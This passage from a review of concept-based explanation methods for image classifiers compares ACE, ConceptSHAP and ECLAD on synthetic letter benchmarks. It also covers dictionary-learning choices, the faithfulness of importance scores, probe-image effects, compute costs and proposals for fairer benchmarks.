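| CO | A C or an O, both foil-textured | Plus sign, background |
| colorGB | A blue letter, or the same letters in green | Plus sign, background, sometimes a second green letter |
| isA | A blue A, or another blue letter from B to H | Background |

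Each dataset has 200 images per class. Posada-Moreno and colleagues added two sets of industrial photographs with defect masks and trained five CNN architectures on each dataset with 20 random seeds. That makes 800 networks if they ran every combination. They then applied ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD to the networks.

To compare a concept with a primitive, the benchmark needs a mask for the concept too. ECLAD produces one directly. For ACE, the researchers segment each image and test every segment for the concept. For ConceptSHAP, they enlarge the concept's scores to the size of the image and apply a threshold. The distance from primitive $p$ to concept $c$ in image $x$ adds up, over all pixels of the primitive, how far away the nearest pixel of the concept is:

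$$d_{p \to c}(x) = \sum_{q \in p} \min_{r \in c} \lVert q - r \rVert$$

The benchmark adds the distance in the other direction and averages the sum over all images to get $\mathrm{DST}_{p,c}$. Suppose a primitive covers pixels 1 to 3 of a single row. A concept on pixels 3 to 5 has a distance of 3 in each direction, so the sum is 6. The sum is 18 for a concept on pixels 5 to 7 and 36 for one on pixels 8 to 10. Ordinary overlap scores would be zero for both of the last two concepts. Posada-Moreno and colleagues wanted to tell such cases apart because activations often spread around an object or shift slightly away from it.

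The benchmark assigns every concept to its nearest primitive. A concept is "aligned" if that primitive matters for the class and the distance is below a threshold. Representation correctness is the average distance of the aligned concepts $C_a$, with a minus sign so that 0 is the best possible value:

$$\mathrm{RC} = -\frac{1}{|C_a|}\sum_{c \in C_a} \mathrm{DST}_{p_c,c}$$

Importance correctness is the average absolute importance of the aligned concepts minus that of the unaligned concepts $C_u$, divided by the largest importance:

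$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{\max_c |I_c|}\left(\frac{1}{|C_a|}\sum_{c \in C_a}|I_c| - \frac{1}{|C_u|}\sum_{c \in C_u}|I_c|\right)$$

If the two aligned concepts have importances of 1.0 and 0.6 and the three unaligned ones have 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the result is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The best value is 1.

Neither measure penalises a method for missing a primitive. A method that outlines the B perfectly but finds nothing for the A gets a representation correctness of 0, just as good a score as a method that finds both.

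### How ACE, ConceptSHAP and ECLAD scored

On one ResNet-34 trained on the AB images, ECLAD found separate concepts for the A, the B and the plus sign. ACE found the B and the plus sign but not the A. It also returned many patches of plain background and gave some of them high importance. ConceptSHAP returned two concepts for the B and none for the A or the plus sign. It looks for enough concepts to preserve accuracy, and it doesn't need the A for that because every image without a B contains an A.

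The paper plots the averages over all seeds for the AB, CO and leather datasets but doesn't tabulate them. On representation correctness, ECLAD scored about the same as ACE and consistently better than ConceptSHAP. ACE did better when the important part had a clear border, as in the leather dataset, and ECLAD did better when it didn't, as with the right side of the O, the only part that distinguishes it from a C. ECLAD scored highest on importance correctness, though probably not in every case, since the paper reports this for "all experiments" in one passage and for most combinations of dataset and network in another.

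The comparison also put ACE at an unnecessary disadvantage. ACE received 20 images per class, whereas ECLAD received up to 200 and Ghorbani and colleagues had used 50. The benchmark also computed ACE's TCAV scores at the pooled output just before the fully connected layers. In four of the five architectures, a single linear layer follows, so each CAV can score only 0 or 1, as in the tests on concrete. The benchmark rescales the score to $2 \times \mathrm{TCAV} - 1$ and takes the absolute value, so a score of 0 or 1 counts as fully important. A patch of background can then look unimportant only if some of the 50 CAVs trained for it score 0 and others score 1. An earlier layer might have given ACE a better result.

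Posada-Moreno and colleagues tuned ConceptSHAP more carefully, trying settings across ten orders of magnitude. Still, they designed both the benchmark and ECLAD, one of the three methods it compares. The benchmark's scores require masks, and only ECLAD was built to produce them.

The paper also applies ECLAD to two sets of real images. On photographs of retinas, the most important concepts of a DenseNet-121 showed small aneurysms (importance 1.0), fatty deposits (0.8) and thin blood vessels (0.7). None specifically showed large haemorrhages, which doctors also look for. On metal castings, the most important concept covered all the defects, and the second (0.49) showed well-formed inner edges, so the network seems to have treated a good edge as evidence too. The background scored 0. Posada-Moreno and colleagues write that ACE and ConceptSHAP gave uninformative concepts in both cases, but they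 judged this by eye, a practice the benchmark was meant to replace.

### Whether the networks learned the letters

The scores are valid only if each network uses the parts that define the classes. Posada-Moreno and colleagues state this assumption and, to make it more likely to hold, use simple images, balanced irrelevant parts, training until convergence and many random seeds. They also acknowledge that a network may learn only some of the important parts.

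Suppose a network has learned what a B looks like and labels everything else as an A. An accurate explanation would give the B an importance of 1 and the A an importance of 0. If the unaligned concepts again average 0.1, importance correctness is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, well below the 0.7 in the earlier example, even though the explanation is accurate. This may have happened in the ResNet-34 example, where ECLAD's concept for the A isn't among the two that the paper describes as most important. Using many seeds doesn't solve the problem if most networks take the same shortcut.

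The CO images raise a related difficulty because a network can recognise a C by the gap on its right, where there is nothing to mask. One ResNet-18 had a concept in that gap, and the distance measure still linked it to the C because the gap is close to the letter. A superpixel method can hardly return such a concept, since the gap has no border of its own.

The assumption would be easy to test because the images are generated. Researchers could redraw each test image without the A, without the B or without the plus sign, and record how the class scores change. Goyal and colleagues did something similar with their coloured bars. A benchmark could then score importance against the changes measured for each network, instead of using one answer key for the whole dataset.

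### Clustering and factorisation on the same activations

A different comparison keeps the activations fixed and changes only the algorithm that finds concepts in them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as different ways to learn a dictionary of concept vectors.

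They ran k-means, PCA and NMF on the last layer of EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. Five measures describe the results:

- Reconstruction error is the size of what the weighted sums leave out, relative to the activations.
- Sparsity reflects how few concepts each activation uses. Fel and colleagues define it as the share of non-zero weights, but their numbers fit the share of zeros. K-means scores 0.95, which is what 20 concepts with one in use would give.
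- Stability measures how much the concept vectors change when the method runs on different subsets of 1,000 images. Lower is better, so the number is presumably 1 minus the cosine similarity of matched vectors.
- Distribution distance compares all the reconstructed activations with all the original ones.
- The out-of-distribution score measures how far a reconstructed activation lies from the nearest real ones.

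Each cell gives the values for EfficientNetV2, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 in that order.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60, 0.54, 0.73 | 0.72, 0.66, 0.84 | 0.63, 0.57, 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.68, 0.44, 0.64 |
| Stability (lower is better) | 0.41, 0.38, 0.43 | 0.07, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.14, 0.16 |
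| Distribution distance (lower is better) | 0.47, 0.17, 0.24 | 0.46, 0.21, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.21, 0.24 |
| Out-of-distribution score (lower is better) | 2.44, 0.36, 0.16 | 1.76, 0.29, 0.15 | 1.98, 0.29, 0.15 |

PCA reconstructs best, as the mathematics guarantees, but its concepts change most from one subset of images to another. K-means is the most stable and the sparsest, and it reconstructs worst because it replaces every activation with a single cluster centre. Fel and colleagues choose NMF as a compromise. Their numbers allow this choice without forcing it. On ResNet-50, NMF ties with k-means on the last two measures and loses to it on stability and sparsity, so its advantage comes down to an error of 0.57 instead of 0.66. An engineer who wants the same concepts every time might prefer k-means. (Fel was also the lead author of CRAFT, which uses NMF.)

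The errors are large for all three algorithms. If the error of 0.57 for NMF on ResNet-50 is a ratio of lengths, NMF leaves out about a third of the squared length of the activations. The five measures don't test whether the classifier depends on the missing part.

The paper includes sparse autoencoders in its formula and in a picture of concepts for the class "rabbit", but not in its table, so it gives no numbers for how they compare with k-means or NMF. The benchmarks for sparse autoencoders described earlier compare them mainly with one another.

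### Which importance score ranks concepts best

Because Fel and colleagues write every method in the same form, they can also change the importance score while keeping the same concepts. They tested eight scores by removing concepts from the weighted sum in order of importance, by adding them to an empty sum, and by checking whether a score predicts the effect of removing random groups of concepts. In ResNet-50, the scores became more faithful towards the end of the network.

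At the last layer before the classifier, four of the scores provably give the best possible ranking of concepts: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE. Only a linear step remains after that layer, so each concept adds a fixed amount to the logit, equal to its weight in the activation multiplied by the effect of one unit of that concept. These four scores are optimal because they rank concepts by that product.

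The gradient alone, which TCAV uses, ignores how much of the concept is present. In the earlier toy layer, one unit of rubber added 1.5 to the "van" logit and one unit of metal added 0.5. An image with 0.2 units of rubber and 1 unit of metal therefore gets 0.3 from the rubber and 0.5 from the metal, but the gradient still ranks rubber first. In the linear case, CRAFT's Sobol index ranks the concepts correctly except when some of them lower the class logit.

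The proof covers only the ranking, not the concepts. If NMF merges pinholes with shadows, all four scores will rank the merged concept correctly, but the engineer will still not know which of the two matters.

Scores for single images can also reveal unreliable cues that one importance score for the whole class would hide. Fel and colleagues record how often each concept is the most important one, and how accurate the classifier is on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time.

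### Newer comparisons and who runs them

Two later studies apply measures like those of the ECLAD benchmark to time series, such as sensor readings, instead of images. *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts* (Holzapfel et al., 2025) compares ECLAD-ts, an adapted version of ECLAD, with the original ECLAD, ConceptSHAP and MultiVISION. On the paper's synthetic data, both versions of ECLAD located the planted patterns better than the other two methods, and ECLAD-ts had the highest importance correctness, though on one dataset all the methods had similar averages.

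*CENDRe* (2026) introduces a rival method and reports a different ranking. ECLAD-ts was again the best at locating patterns, scoring 0.741 against 0.704 for the next method, and it led on all nine datasets of one family. But its importance score averaged 0.556, the lowest of the five methods, while the best version of CENDRe reached 0.858. ECLAD-ts also varied most between runs. The paper attributes this to its broad masks, which cover the planted pattern but don't follow the moments that influence the model.

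ECLAD-ts therefore scored best on importance in the paper that introduced it and worst in a competitor's paper. Other methods have also beaten their rivals in their own developers' tests. ConceptSHAP beat ACE, PCA and k-means on the synthetic images of Yeh and colleagues, but did worst at locating concepts in the ECLAD benchmark. SPACE beat ACE in the tests by Posada-Moreno and colleagues, HU-MCD beat ACE and MCD in those by Grobrügge and colleagues, and ABC beat CRAFT in a matching game that its developers ran. None of this implies bad faith, since developers build tests around the weakness they set out to fix and know best how to tune their own method. But the results are better evidence that each weakness exists than of how the methods rank overall.

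### How the images and settings change the explanation

Every extraction method runs a set of images, often called probe images, through the classifier, and a different set can produce a different explanation of the same network. In Fel and colleagues' stability tests, the concept vectors changed between subsets of images, especially for PCA, even though the subsets came from the same classes of the same dataset. PCA looks for directions in which the activations vary, so it may overlook a dog's head if every probe image of a dog shows the head.

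Importance scores also depend on the probe images. In the earlier example of ECLAD's score, pinholes had an average sensitivity of 0.6 in defective castings and 0.1 in sound ones, a contrast of 0.5. If deformed edges have a contrast of 0.3, their relative importance is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the engineer instead picks sound castings without pinholes, the contrast for pinholes rises to 0.6 and the relative importance of deformed edges falls to 0.5, although the classifier is the same.

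In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that methods relying on images with labelled concepts can explain the same model very differently when the probe dataset changes. They suggest that an explanation may not hold beyond the images that produced it. A factory that extracts concepts from last year's photographs should probably repeat the extraction after changing its camera.

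A method's settings also affect the concepts it finds. Posada-Moreno and colleagues varied the number of clusters in ECLAD on the ABplus images. Five clusters put the X, the plus sign and the asterisk into one concept, ten separated them, and 50 split the B into its centre and its surroundings. The importance scores were more stable, since the pieces of the B still ranked highest.

The layer tests in ECLAD seem to conflict with those of Fel and colleagues, who found that the last layer gave the best concepts. In ECLAD, a single late layer missed symbols such as the asterisk and blurred the outlines of the letters, which is why ECLAD combines four layers. But these symbols have no bearing on the class, so a late layer may have dropped them because the network no longer needs them. If so, an explanation of the decision should leave them out. The combined layers are the better choice for listing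 everything the network can distinguish.

### What the methods cost to run

The main cost is the number of times the classifier has to process an image. For $N_e$ images and $N_k$ classes, the ECLAD paper counts

$$\text{ECLAD: } (1 + N_k)N_e \qquad \text{ACE: } (1 + n_p)N_e + 2N_k K n_b$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of segments per image (at most 145), $K$ is the number of concepts per class, and $n_b$ is the number of examples used to train each CAV. The ACE formula is for an improved version that stores activations for reuse. ECLAD also computes one gradient per image and class.

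*Scalable Concept Extraction in Industry 4.0*, which shares two authors with the ECLAD paper, gives a higher count for ECLAD's importance score, with one evaluation per image for every combination of concept and class. It then proposes a score that needs only one evaluation per image, plus one to find the concepts. This score combines all the logits into a single number, which grows as they move apart, and uses that number in place of a separate score for each class. However, the number alone does not show which class a concept supports.

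The table applies these formulas to a small factory dataset and to one with as many classes as ImageNet. ECLAD uses 10 concepts, and ACE uses 25 concepts per class and 40 examples per CAV.

| Method | 2 classes, 200 images | 1,000 classes, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| ECLAD, count in the ECLAD paper | 600 | 50 million |
| ECLAD, count in *Scalable Concept Extraction* | 4,200 | 500 million |
| ECLAD with the cheaper score | 400 | 100,000 |
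| ACE | up to 33,200 | up to 9.3 million |

For a factory with two classes, ECLAD needs far fewer evaluations than ACE by either count. With 1,000 classes, the original ECLAD needs more computation than ACE, and Posada-Moreno and colleagues recommend it for fewer than about 20 classes. The score that takes less computation removes this limit.

The number of evaluations ConceptSHAP needs does not depend on the number of classes, but estimating its Shapley values takes many samples, and each sample requires retraining part of the method. The benchmark used 100 samples per concept. With 10 concepts and 30 validation images, this comes to 90,000 evaluations even for a single round of retraining per sample. PACE also has to learn its concepts over many passes through the data.

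Running time depends on more than the number of evaluations. In the benchmark, ECLAD was the fastest, followed by ConceptSHAP and then ACE. ACE was slow because the researchers ran SLIC and k-means on CPUs, while ConceptSHAP's many evaluations ran on a GPU. ECLAD's drawback is that its large descriptors take up a lot of memory.

To show an inspector the concepts in a new photograph, ECLAD and ConceptSHAP need only one evaluation. ACE has to segment the photograph and evaluate each segment separately, which could be too slow on a production line.

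### No test of all three principles

No published study seems to run patch extraction, an autoencoder and a network with built-in concept layers on the same task. The ECLAD benchmark comes closest, but it includes no constrained network and no autoencoder that generates images. Fel and colleagues compare algorithms on fixed activations. Tests of bottleneck models, such as the one by Koh and colleagues, compare the accuracy and concept errors of these models with those of unconstrained networks, without running ACE or ECLAD on the unconstrained networks.

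A fair test would have to account for the fact that the constrained network is a different classifier. If a bottleneck model relies on pinholes and an ordinary CNN relies on the yellow line from the faulty mould, ACE is right to report the line for the CNN, but a benchmark with pinholes as the correct answer would rank ACE lower.

Each constrained network therefore needs an unconstrained version with the same architecture, training images and random seed, but no concept layer or concept loss. The extraction methods would run on both networks. Comparing their accuracy shows how much the constraint reduces it, and editing the images would show whether both networks rely on the same parts. If ACE or an autoencoder finds the yellow line in the bottleneck model as well, the units for the named concepts are leaking extra information or detecting the wrong feature.

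The methods also need a common form of answer. ECLAD returns masks, CaCE returns the effect of a concept without a location, and a bottleneck returns concept values. All of these could be turned into a prediction of how far the class score will fall if the pinholes are removed from an image. With generated images, researchers could redraw the image without pinholes and measure the actual fall in each network. They would then be measuring whether the network learned the intended features instead of assuming it did, and the test would not favour methods that draw masks.

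The images should contain a planted shortcut, such as a line that accompanies 90% of the defects, and the constrained network's concept list should omit it. Otherwise the bottleneck would be given the answer in advance. The bottleneck also learns from concept labels that ACE and ECLAD don't receive. Running TCAV with the same labelled images would be a useful control, because it would separate the benefit of the labels from that of the architecture. Every method should get the same probe images and a similar amount of tuning, preferably by people who developed none of them.
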